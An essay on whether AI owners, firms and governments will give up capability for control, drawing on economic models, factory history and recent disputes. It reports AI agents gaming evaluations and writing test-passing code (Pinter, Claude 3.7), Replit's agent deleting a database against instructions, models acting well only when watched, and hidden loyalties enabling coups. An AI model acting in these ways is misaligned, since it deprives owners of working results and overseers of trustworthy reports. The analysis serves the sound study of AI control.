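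Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argues that AI is code and computers, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people", and not a living thing shaped by evolution to fight for survival, as quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023). He is an owner of AI capital himself, as his fund backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022, according to TIME.

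If Andreessen is right, owners will not have to choose between control and capability, because control comes with ownership. The standard reply is Russell's example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which resists being switched off even without a survival instinct because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. Ownership also gives a company only formal authority over its software, meaning the right to decide what it does, but the control Andreessen has in mind requires real authority, meaning the ability to make those decisions stick.

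The commercial argument requires weaker assumptions than any of these. It can hold even if designers are careless and machines have bad goals, as long as someone who pays for the results notices and objects. Two economic models from late 2026 are about how well that works.

### How prices discipline an AI agent

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter models an economy in which firms hand their computing capacity to AI agents that do not entirely share their goals. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, but the paper gives his own views. Each agent splits its firm's capacity, *A*, between useful work, *a*, and an unauthorised task, *b*. For example, a software agent might use *b* to pass performance evaluations without producing the software its owner wants. The owner knows about this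 tendency but cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity.

The agent cares about two things, the firm's profit and a "proxy score" from the unauthorised task. It chooses *b* to maximise

*J* = *m* Π(*A* − *b*) + ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

Here Π is the profit from useful work, *m* is the fraction of that profit people can expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster, and ψ is the weight the agent gives to its score. Because of the logarithm, each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before, and *b*₀ sets how quickly the gains shrink.

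An agent that diverts some of its capacity keeps going until the next unit would cost as much in expected profit as it adds to the score:

*m* Π′(*a*) = ψ / (*b*₀ + *b*)

The left side is the expected profit from one more unit of useful work, and the right side is the gain in score from one more unit of diversion. If even the first diverted unit adds less to the score than it costs in profit, the agent diverts nothing, so an agent can have a bad goal and never act on it.

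Markets affect the left side of this equation. Suppose agents throughout the software industry start gaming their evaluations. The amount of useful AI work falls, so firms want fewer human engineers to work alongside it, and engineers' wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, which gives each agent a reason to return to useful work. Pinter calls this effect price discipline.

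Wages have a fairly modest effect in his main numerical example. If agents halve their useful work, the profit from one more unit of it rises by about 59% at the old wage, because useful work has become scarce. Once wages have fallen, the rise is about 74%.

This discipline works only because the agent wants its firm to make money. An agent that cared only about its score would ignore wages. The assumption is reasonable for an agent trained in part on business results, but it means the model starts with agents already partly aligned with their owners.

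### How a shared risk weakens the discipline

In the model, as agents across the economy divert more capacity, the probability *q* of a common loss that destroys part of total output also rises. Pinter cites a July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a reminder that an agent can affect systems outside its own firm. A failure can also spread through systems that many firms share, even if no agent intends harm.

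If a loss occurs with probability *q* and a fraction ρ of output survives it, people can expect to keep a fraction *m* = 1 − *q* + ρ*q* of output. With a 10% chance of losing half of output, *m* is 0.95. The loss reduces profits but not the agent's score. For example, a coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster wipes out the firm's income tomorrow. A higher risk therefore makes useful work less attractive compared with gaming the test. This effect would disappear if the loss reduced the score by the same proportion as profits.

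Expectations can then become self-fulfilling, so the same economy can settle into either low or high diversion. When agents expect little diversion, they expect profits to survive, which makes useful work attractive, so they divert little. If they instead expect a lot of diversion, they turn to the unauthorised task because they expect profits to be destroyed anyway.

Pinter's main example has a good equilibrium and a bad one, with an unstable equilibrium between them. His formulas give the approximate results below, on a scale where output would be 100 if no agent diverted anything. A common loss destroys 99% of output.

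| Capacity diverted | Output before any loss | Chance of the common loss | Average output left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (good) | 99 | 14% | 85 |
| 35% (unstable) | 92 | 83% | 16 |
| 87% (bad) | 66 | 99% | 1.5 |

These parameters are illustrative and deliberately extreme. The agents care about their scores equally in all three rows, so an owner who had seen an agent only in the good equilibrium would not know how it would behave in the bad one.

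The good equilibrium can also vanish suddenly. In the example, ψ is 0.023. Diversion rises gradually as ψ increases, but above about 0.027 only the bad equilibrium remains. When ψ is between about 0.017 and 0.020, agents might divert nothing, but the bad equilibrium is also possible.

### When owners build too much AI

Each owner in the model considers what its own agent will do but treats wages and the shared risk as given, because one small firm hardly affects either. When every owner reasons this way, their firms can together install more AI capacity than is good for people, for three reasons.

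More capacity raises demand for workers, which raises wages and makes useful AI work less profitable. Agents therefore divert more of the new capacity than each owner expected. The extra diversion also makes people more likely to suffer a common loss, and that risk further weakens agents' interest in profit.

Pinter gives an example in which one more unit of capacity costs 0.200 in units of human welfare. Owners install capacity until their own benefit from another unit is also 0.200, but by then the benefit to people as a whole is only about 0.141. Welfare would be highest with about 14% less AI.

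The result holds only if some diversion is already taking place and the risk feedback is moderate, meaning that one extra unit of expected diversion induces less than one further unit. The second condition is met at the good and bad equilibria but not at the unstable one. If owners could prevent diversion altogether, the gap between private and social benefit would close. Overinvestment here results from imperfect control, so better control would make more AI worth having.

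With two industries, the result can reverse. Suppose people want both software and the devices that run it, and agents divert a great deal in the software industry but almost nothing in the device industry. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. Its price rises, so software agents have more reason to do useful work. Device makers do not count this benefit when they decide how much AI to buy, so they may buy too little.

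In Pinter's example, software agents divert 61% of their capacity and device agents divert 0.25%. Expanding AI in devices lowers total diversion slightly and raises welfare, while expanding it in software does the opposite. He tried 27 combinations of how much weight the two kinds of agent place on their scores. Expanding AI in devices raised welfare in 25 of them, but total diversion fell in only 14 of those 25. In the other 11, the extra useful production outweighed the extra risk.

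The reversal depends on how easily customers can replace one product with the other. If they switch readily from software to devices, software's price rises too little to offset higher wages, and the benefit disappears. A government that wanted to tax AI capacity would therefore need to know a lot about each industry. In the main example, a small tax on the software industry's AI helps, but one on the device industry's AI hurts. An equal tax on both helped in all 27 cases.

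### Whether owners will pay for verification

According to the self-interest argument, owners will spend money on control, and Pinter extends the model to let them do so. Owners can buy verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for a coding agent to get credit for code that doesn't do what the firm needs. Each additional unit of verification lowers ψ by the same proportion, and the cost of verification rises with the square of the amount bought.

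Owners do buy verification, which reduces diversion, and they do not necessarily buy too little of it. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, wages rise, and each owner earns less from the extra work than it had expected. Without a shared risk, people would be better off if all firms verified slightly less. With a shared risk, verification also makes a common loss less likely, so verifying slightly less could leave people better or worse off.

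In this model, if firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification, useful output stays about the same at first, because better control makes up for the lost capacity. Agents divert less, the shared risk falls, and welfare rises. Owners want control and pay for it, but they still spend too much on capacity compared with control.

That conclusion assumes that verification works. A real agent might recognise a hidden test, in which case the owner would be paying for unreliable reassurance. The model also begins with many small agents acting separately, whereas a few companies supply most of the best AI. When Pinter lets a single controller direct the agents of many firms, this concentration can reduce diversion or increase it. The controller has more reason to avoid a common loss, since its own clients would suffer much of it, but it also takes into account that diversion lowers those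 clients' wage bills, which makes diversion cheaper.

Nobody has measured how much capacity agents divert across an economy, so Pinter asked four language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) to estimate the main parameters for an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms. He collected three sets of answers under each model's name. Their central estimates imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, that the probability of a shared loss is 0.1% to 1.3%, and that there is no separate bad equilibrium. The shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

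These numbers are not evidence that diversion is low, because the language models supplied low diversion as an assumption, as Pinter acknowledges, and the reliability of such systems is in question. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply common-loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. The exercise does suggest that the feedback between risk and diversion is weak if diversion is as low as assumed.

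### When a provider and its customers invest in safety

In Pinter's model, nobody can switch to a supplier whose AI behaves better. Pinter thinks competition between suppliers could be another source of discipline, and suggests it as a subject for later work. The discipline he studies comes mostly from the prices of labour and goods, so his model cannot show whether buyers would reject disobedient AI.

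*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives customers a larger role. In it, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer travellers' questions. The model saves the agencies money but sometimes causes accidents. For example, it might give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. Only the agencies bear these losses, but the provider has a reason to care about them because it can charge more for a safer model.

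The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency decides whether to pay for more safety training of its own, and then how much to sell. More training data makes accidents rarer, but each additional example helps less than the last.

Suppose an agency's yearly accident losses are $1,000,000 divided by the number of safety examples, and each example costs $1. The agency's total cost is lowest with 1,000 examples, which leave it with $1,000 a year in accident losses. If the provider has already supplied the equivalent of 600, the agency adds 400, and if the provider has supplied 1,500, it adds none. If accidents became four times as costly, the agency would want twice as many examples, but eliminating accidents completely would never be worth the expense.

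Competition generally makes each agency spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, which benefits the agency but not the industry. However, competition also reduces profits and sales, so each agency has less to protect. An industry with more agencies, or more similar products, can therefore end up with less safety training in total.

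The provider's training helps every customer at once, but the provider receives only part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement would cost the provider $600 and save each of ten agencies $100. The agencies would gain $1,000 in total, so the improvement is worth making. But if the provider can bargain for only half of each agency's gain, it would collect $500 and so does not make the improvement. The agencies would pay for it as a group, but each negotiates separately. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more when it has more customers or more bargaining power, and when it charges a subscription instead of a fee for each unit of text. With enough customers, it may invest so much that they don't need to add anything.

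This is the best support for the self-interest argument in either model, because a company that pays nothing for its language model's mistakes still spends money to prevent them. But the choice Tsoy models is narrower than the one between an obedient system and a capable one. He assumes that additional safety training never makes the language model less useful, so owners give up money for safety but no capability. He also leaves out catastrophic risks, and his main measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers from accidents. By that measure, fierce competition can lead firms to spend too much on safety, but counting consumers' losses, such as a traveller's from bad advice, might change that result.

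### What happens when customers complain

Companies have changed their products after customers complained about uncontrolled behaviour by coding agents. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent deleted his live database after he told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly, and the company began separating the databases that agents experiment on from those that businesses depend on.

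Programmers also complained in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code to pass particular tests without solving the problem. When Anthropic released its next models that May, it advertised that they were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts on tasks prone to them. Anthropic presumably advertised this because it thought customers would pay for it.

The two cases support different parts of the argument. Replit used a form of capability control by changing what its agent could access, and customers lose little by it. Anthropic tried to change how the model behaves, which is harder to do and to check. Neither company withdrew its product while it looked for a solution. Shortcuts persisted, and Pinter cites 2026 research in which coding agents' measured success still differed from what people had asked them to do.

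An older example comes from LeCun's debate with Russell. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He took this as proof that companies can quickly change a machine's objective when problems appear. Russell replied that it proved the opposite, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. The company did correct the objective, but only after using it on a large part of the world's population.

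Buyers and owners also accept poor control when a product is useful enough. In the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, LeCun, who then worked at Meta, called current AI "not very controllable" but very useful, and said that Meta was pushing it while trying to make it more reliable. The customer in the $100 example behaves the same way. Meta's approach is hard to reconcile with the idea that owners simply refuse to build what they cannot control.

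### Failures that owners can see, survive and pay for

The market worked reasonably well in the Replit case because Lemkin noticed the damage, still had a business afterwards, and bore the loss himself. He could therefore complain to a company that wanted to keep its customers. The self-interest argument is weaker when any of these conditions is missing.

Customers can punish only the failures that somebody detects, and even a careful owner may miss some. A deleted database is obvious, but code that cheats on a test may seem to work until it fails months later. The agencies in Tsoy's model know how accident rates depend on training, which makes their decision much easier than a real buyer's.

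This argument assumes that whoever chooses the system bears the losses it causes. In the earlier example of the office models, if each overstep does $1,000 of damage and $800 of that falls on strangers whose data the agent exposes, the productive model is worth $9,000 − 5 × $200 = $8,000 to the customer, who prefers it to the obedient one at $7,500. When everyone's losses are counted, the productive model is worth only $4,000. Liability law and insurance can return some of the cost to the customer and the company that sells the model, but without them, self-interest leads both to favour the model that does more harm.

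Learning from failures also requires surviving them. LeCun compares AI to the jet airliner, which engineers made extremely safe over decades. He told TIME in *Yann LeCun* that nobody would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. The magazine's editors noted that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety killed thousands of passengers. Airlines could learn from those crashes because each one destroyed a single aircraft and investigators were still alive to study it. The accident statistics in Pinker's history likewise depend on a long series of accidents, each limited enough for others to learn from it.

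LeCun argues that people would not release a dangerous system. He is quoted in the comments on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* as saying that, at worst, nobody will work out how to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them". One commenter replied that the real disagreement is about how much warning developers will get and how reliably a company such as Meta would stop. Self-interest gives owners a reason to heed a clear warning, but it does not ensure that they get one.

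Even an owner who understands the danger may accept more of it than other people would. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the debate between LeCun and Russell, suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem while Russell was not. For the owner of a company worth $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of losing everything is an average loss of $1 billion, so the risk is worth taking if the product is expected to earn more than that. If the failure would kill everyone, the same 0.1% is an average loss of about eight million lives, almost all of them people who own no shares in the company.

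## The case that owners and rulers will give up performance to keep power

Besides preventing accidents, an owner may want to control a system as a way of controlling people, such as workers who might strike or rivals who want the owner's position. An owner who values this power might choose a weaker system that protects it over a stronger one that is just as safe and would earn more.

The idea is much older than AI. Historians have argued for fifty years over whether factory owners gave up performance to keep power, and economists have built models of rulers who do.

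### Why work moved into factories

Before factories, English merchants often "put out" their work. They delivered raw wool or cotton to families who spun and wove it at home, then collected the cloth and paid for it. The families decided when to work and how hard.

*What Do Bosses Do?* (Marglin, 1974) argues that employers moved people into factories to take away their control over how much they worked. Marglin thought better technology had little to do with it, because cottages and early factories used much the same equipment, including hand looms and the spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once. The factory added supervision, which made people work longer and steal less material.

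Marglin did not think employers lost money by this. *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (Berg, 1988) quotes his view that supervision "could and did reduce costs without being technologically superior". Suppose a family works 50 hours a week at home and makes cloth worth 100, of which it keeps 80 and the merchant gets 20. In a factory, the same family works 65 hours and makes cloth worth 120, but still receives 80. The factory is less efficient, because output per hour falls from 2 to about 1.85, but it is more profitable for the employer, who gets 40 instead of the merchant's 20.

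The economic historian David Landes replied that employers' wish for control could not explain the rise of factories, since employers had presumably always wanted control. He argued that home production was so cheap that factories could compete only once they had powered machinery, which he called "the muscle". The economist Paul Samuelson had earlier argued, against theories like Marglin's, that if bosses add nothing to production, workers should be able to set up on their own and undersell them.

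Berg thinks Marglin and Landes both oversimplify. Many home workers could not set up on their own because they owed money to the merchant who supplied them. Merchants had this power mainly where labour was plentiful, and workers kept more independence where it was scarce. Landes understated how hard people fought the machines. In 1779 mobs attacked ten factories and effectively destroyed a mill part-owned by Richard Arkwright, who had patented the water frame, a spinning machine.

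Arkwright's water frame is the best evidence in Berg's paper that a wish for control shaped a technology. The version he patented in 1769 was small, and a spinner could turn it by hand in a cottage. But his partnership licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. A historian Berg quotes suspected that Arkwright feared cottagers would copy the machine at home, where he could not enforce his patent. By the time he lost the patent in 1785, nobody thought of using the technique on a smaller scale. If the historian is right, Arkwright held back a useful form of his own invention to keep control of it, though he did so to control imitators and make money.

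The economist Oliver Williamson offered a less sinister explanation for factories, arguing that bringing workers under one roof saved on transport and inventory and made quality easier to check. If he was right, employers gained control and efficiency from the same decision, which makes it hard to tell which they were after.

### Record-playback and numerical control

A later case offers better evidence of motive because some of the engineers were still alive to explain their decisions. *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979) describes how American industry automated machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into parts. Skilled machinists ran these tools by hand, and after the Second World War engineers developed two ways to automate the work.

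General Electric (GE) and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing back the tape produced identical parts. In numerical control, programmers converted a blueprint into a mathematical description of the cutting tool's path and then into coded instructions, so the knowledge no longer came from a machinist. Industry adopted numerical control, and GE never really marketed record-playback.

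Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took decisions away from the shop floor. Machinists often held back output. One reason was that they expected management to cut the piece rate if they worked too fast. In 1946 they had led the biggest strike in GE's history. With record-playback, they would still have set the machine's speed. Someone who saw a demonstration asked for a system that "will do what we say, not what we do". A GE engineer who worked on both technologies told Noble that numerical control gave management control of the process, and asked why management shouldn't have it.

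Critics attribute the same choice to efficiency. Hamilton (1997), in *Continuous Path*, points out that record-playback multiplied a machinist's mistakes along with his skill. Engineers designing a turbine might need dozens of prototype blades, and a single error could be expensive and dangerous. As they began to design such parts mathematically, it also made sense to send the design straight to the machine. Noble himself conceded that record-playback could not make the most complex aircraft parts, which required the tool to move along four or five axes, so for those parts, at least, the more controllable technology was also the more capable one.

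The case for numerical control was weaker for simpler parts, but the people who chose it did not bear most of the cost. The US Air Force spent at least $62 million developing and spreading the technology between 1949 and 1959. It bought more than 100 machines for its contractors and paid the contractors to learn to use them. Before that, only one machine-tool builder had invested its own money in the technology. The fact that managers accepted free equipment that increased their authority does not show that they would have given up profits for it. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, reports that the labour historian David Brody criticised Noble's later book on the subject partly for a gap between what the military wanted and what corporations wanted.

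Two of Noble's smaller examples support his argument better. At one company, management let machine operators work without a foreman or punch clock, schedule their own parts and learn some programming. Morale improved, and absenteeism, turnover and scrap all fell. After a few years the company ended the experiment, saying that the union wanted to extend it to other areas and plants. In Connecticut, Noble asked two managers why operators could not write their own programs. They gave technical reasons, and after Noble had answered each one, one of the managers admitted that management did not want operators to write programs.

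Even these examples don't make clear whether the managers wanted power or profit. A more independent workforce might later have bargained for higher wages, so ending a successful experiment could have increased profits. Noble recognised that breaking workers' resistance and improving a machine can look the same on a balance sheet, and he thought this was a reason to look at social relations as well as accounts. An economist could equally conclude that managers wanted control because it was worth money.

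Numerical control also gave managers less power than some of them had hoped. In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die software company, wrote that he had never seen the technology introduced successfully without an experienced machinist in charge. He also claimed that small workshops were its main users. The journalist James Fallows replied that plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled machines, but also 60% of all machine tools, so by then large plants were no more likely than small ones to use the technology. Adler (1987), in *Automation and skill*, found that recent research in several countries suggested that automation improved workers' skills when firms used it effectively.

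### Why some rulers block new technology

A government can resist an efficient technology for decades without the risk of bankruptcy that a factory owner would face. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that a ruler might do so because innovation can weaken the advantages that keep the ruler in office, which they call the political replacement effect. A new technology makes a country richer, and a ruler could in principle allow it and tax the gains, but someone else would collect those taxes if the ruler lost office.

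In their model, a ruler blocks technology only if political competition is limited and the ruler's power is under threat. The invented numbers below show why. Being in power is worth 100 to the ruler, and the technology would add 20.

| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power if the ruler blocks | Chance if the ruler allows | Average value of blocking | Average value of allowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
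| Secure | 99% | 98% | 99 | 117.6 |
| Threatened | 90% | 50% | 90 | 60 |
| Strongly contested | 10% | 9% | 10 | 10.8 |

A secure ruler allows the technology because it barely affects the chance of staying in power. A ruler facing strong competition also allows it, because someone who will probably lose office anyway has little advantage left to protect. Only a ruler with a good position that the technology would undermine prefers to block it, even though this keeps the country poorer.

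*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* also finds that rulers are more likely to block technology when being in power is worth more to them. If it were worth 300 instead of 100, and the technology still added 20, even the strongly contested ruler would block it, because 10% of 300 is more than 9% of 320. A foreign threat can make rulers less likely to block technology, since a ruler who keeps the country backward may lose it to an invader. Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why landed elites in Russia and Austria-Hungary held back industry in the nineteenth century while those in Britain and Germany did not.

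The theory predicts that the people most likely to hold back a capable AI system for political reasons are those with a comfortable position that they might lose because of AI, such as the leaders of a one-party state that depends on controlling information. A founder whose votes nobody can dilute has little reason to do so, and neither does a start-up with ten strong rivals.

### Loyal ministers and controlling founders

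Rulers also choose between control and capability when they hire people. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2011) models a dictator choosing a chief minister. An able minister governs better but is also better at judging when a plot against the dictator will succeed, and therefore when to betray him.

Suppose a minister gets 20 for staying loyal, 100 for joining a successful plot and −100 for joining one that fails. One plot in five would succeed with his help. A mediocre minister cannot tell which one, so joining would get him 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 100 = −60 on average, and he stays loyal. An able minister waits for the right plot and joins it. If his ability raises the dictator's income from 100 to 110 but he brings the dictator down one time in five, the dictator gets 0.8 × 110 = 88 on average, less than the 100 he gets with the mediocre minister. A more secure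 dictator, who would fall to only one plot in a hundred, gets 0.99 × 110 = 108.9 with the able minister and hires him.

Egorov and Sonin therefore expect weak and vulnerable dictators to surround themselves with loyal mediocrities. In Acemoglu and Robinson's result, by contrast, the weakest rulers have the least reason to hold back progress. The two results differ because the rulers face different threats. A minister's betrayal can bring down a ruler who would otherwise have survived, so even a weak ruler gains something by avoiding it.

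An AI system with goals of its own would resemble the able minister if it could tell when its owner was watching. It might behave well in every test and disobey only when it could get away with it. A less perceptive system would be safer for the same reason that the mediocre minister is. Owners who feared such disobedience would have a reason to limit what a model knows about its own situation, even if that made it less useful.

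Company founders face a milder version of the same choice. To grow quickly, they usually need outside investors and experienced managers, who tend to want a say in how the company is run. Noam Wasserman, who studies entrepreneurship, calls this a choice between being rich and being king. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), he examined 6,130 American start-ups and found that they were less valuable when the founder still controlled the board or was chief executive. Each additional level of founder control went with a valuation 17% to 22% lower.

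Some founders may therefore be giving up money to keep control, but there are other possible explanations. Investors compete to get into promising companies and can insist on replacing the founder once they have put in a lot of money. A founder whose company has attracted little interest may keep control because nobody else wants it. A founder whose company is desirable enough may not have to choose between money and control. Mark Zuckerberg has kept most of the votes at Meta, and Anthropic's founders kept most of the ordinary votes after a record share sale, although a trust elects most of the board.

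### Workers and soldiers who cannot refuse

Some people on the left expect AI to finish what the managers Noble describes started. To an owner, an obedient system that could do any job would be the ideal employee, because it would need no wages and could not join a union. In 1946 two Canadian physicists recommended automatic machinery in *Fortune* on much the same grounds. Noble recounts their promise that it would never get tired or demand more pay.

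An owner with this motive might buy AI that performs worse than the staff, as long as it is good enough to make the threat of replacement believable. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people at $50,000 each and would lose $500,000 a year by installing AI. If the threat persuades staff to give up a 2% pay rise, the company saves $1 million and comes out ahead.

Beyond that point, however, the argument implies that owners will want more capable AI, because an obedient system that cannot do the work gives an employer no power over the people who can. The desire to depend less on people is also not unique to capitalism, since a state that owned every factory might be just as pleased with a workforce that could not strike.

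In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to political power. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally has always needed help from many people, who can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need to persuade them.

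Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The head of a government or company could openly replace staff with AI that is loyal to him personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that appears to serve everyone, and that system could pass it on to the models it helps develop. Or a small group could have sole access to systems much better than everyone else's at, for example, hacking or military strategy.

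In the first two cases the ruler no longer has to choose between an able minister and a loyal one. A company can copy a single loyal and capable model a million times, so a power-hungry leader would give up no performance. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing it for secret loyalties and giving several parties access to the most powerful systems. These measures would preserve some of the protection that human refusal now provides, but would also make AI harder for its owner to control.

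All of this depends on AI being reliably loyal to someone. *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse* gives reasons to expect that. Developers decide what an AI system sees and what they reward it for, can test it in millions of situations, and can reset it after each experiment. An employer cannot do any of this to a person. Research on controlling AI should therefore advance faster than research on controlling people, and rich individuals and governments will eventually be able to buy "extremely loyal intelligence".

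The essay dates from the time of GPT-4, and its optimism about control relied partly on each new OpenAI model being better behaved than the last. Since then, models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a million tests less reassuring. The essay's warning about power does not depend on perfect control. It points out that a government could already use a model no better than GPT-4 to read its citizens' messages and flag dissent. Such a system could make many mistakes and still frighten people into silence. An important force in the other direction is that running a model costs far less than training it, so skills that only the powerful could once afford may become available to almost everyone.

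### What governments have demanded

The US Department of Defense's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest recent case of a government giving up a capable system because it could not fully control its use. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude later ran on its classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use, and the department pressed Anthropic to drop both restrictions.

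Dario Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance at home was incompatible with democratic values. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, finding that they were probably retaliation for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

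The department was more concerned about Anthropic having a say in how Claude was used than about whether Claude would obey. Officials argued that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. That is a serious argument in a democracy, where voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders. But Anthropic's restrictions worked rather like a soldier or official refusing an order, the protection that Davidson and colleagues fear losing.

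The dispute between the department and Anthropic is only moderate evidence that governments will sacrifice performance for control. The department valued Claude enough to give itself six months to phase it out, but it could also turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI. The decision would have been much harder if Claude had been the only good model. Anthropic was willing to lose government business to keep its restrictions, so both sides gave up something for control.

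The US government has also tried to influence the political content of the AI it buys. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI's answers. The order covers only government purchases, so companies can still sell other models to the public. Its supporters can argue that it improves performance, since a model that alters historical facts to suit an ideology is less accurate. But it also gives the administration in office some influence over what counts as neutral, and gives companies that want federal contracts a reason to guess what officials would like to hear.

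China's rules go much further. Under ethical norms that the government issued in 2021, AI must remain under human control and people should be able to stop a system at any time. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages the overthrow of the state. Chinese officials regularly say that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". The Chinese word for "controllable" also appears in a common phrase for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, so officials who call for controllable AI may want to keep AI from escaping human control, to keep citizens obedient or to reduce reliance on American chips.

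A 2024 technical standard required companies to test their models on at least 500 questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should not refuse. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. Many questions in the second group concerned sensitive subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company could not pass by making a chatbot that avoided politics. Regulators wanted control but limited how much usefulness companies could give up for it.

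The government had also made its 2023 rules less strict before they took effect. An early draft required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which would have been nearly impossible for anyone training a large language model. The final version asked them to take effective measures to improve the data, and exempted systems that companies did not offer to the public. One possible reason, based on Acemoglu and Robinson's model, is that if China's leaders see American AI as an external threat, holding back their own companies could endanger their power more than a few politically awkward answers would.

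Chinese concern about controlling AI involves safety as well as politics. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. A ruling party that believed these warnings would favour controllable AI both to keep power and to prevent catastrophe, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason was behind a particular rule.

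### How xAI changed Grok's views

Owners can also use control over a model to spread their own opinions. xAI, which Elon Musk controlled, changed its chatbot, Grok, several times in 2025. In June, Grok wrote in reply to a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer a "major fail", said Grok was parroting the traditional media and added that he was working on it.

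For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions. By 11 July, more than half of its answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it. The next day Grok named low birth rates, a subject Musk often talks about.

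The changes also had unintended effects. Grok's answers to about a third of the questions, mostly those about social issues, moved to the left. On 8 July, after xAI had told it not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and removed the instructions. A few days later, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it should find out what its maker thought. xAI changed the model's instructions again.

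Musk evidently cared enough about Grok's opinions to accept some embarrassment, but there is little sign that he gave up capability. Grok 4 was among the best models on several benchmarks when xAI released it, the day after the Hitler posts. The episode also didn't stop the Department of Defense from announcing on 14 July that xAI, like Anthropic, would receive a contract worth up to $200 million.

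## The case that competition makes owners choose capability

Elon Musk could push Grok towards his own opinions and still offer one of the best models on the market, but other owners may have to choose between a model they can control and a more capable one. The third view is that they will choose the more capable one, even if they would all rather have control, because a cautious owner loses to a less cautious rival.

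Suppose two companies can each sell either the obedient office model or the productive one described earlier. If both sell the obedient model, each earns $5 billion a year. If both sell the productive model, each earns $4 billion, because they have to compensate some customers for deleted files. If only one sells the productive model, it earns $8 billion and its rival earns $1 billion. Each company therefore earns more by selling the productive model, whatever the other does. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both companies sell the productive model even if their owners sincerely prefer control, and each earns $1 billion a year less than if both had sold the obedient one.

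### A race in which precautions cost time

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

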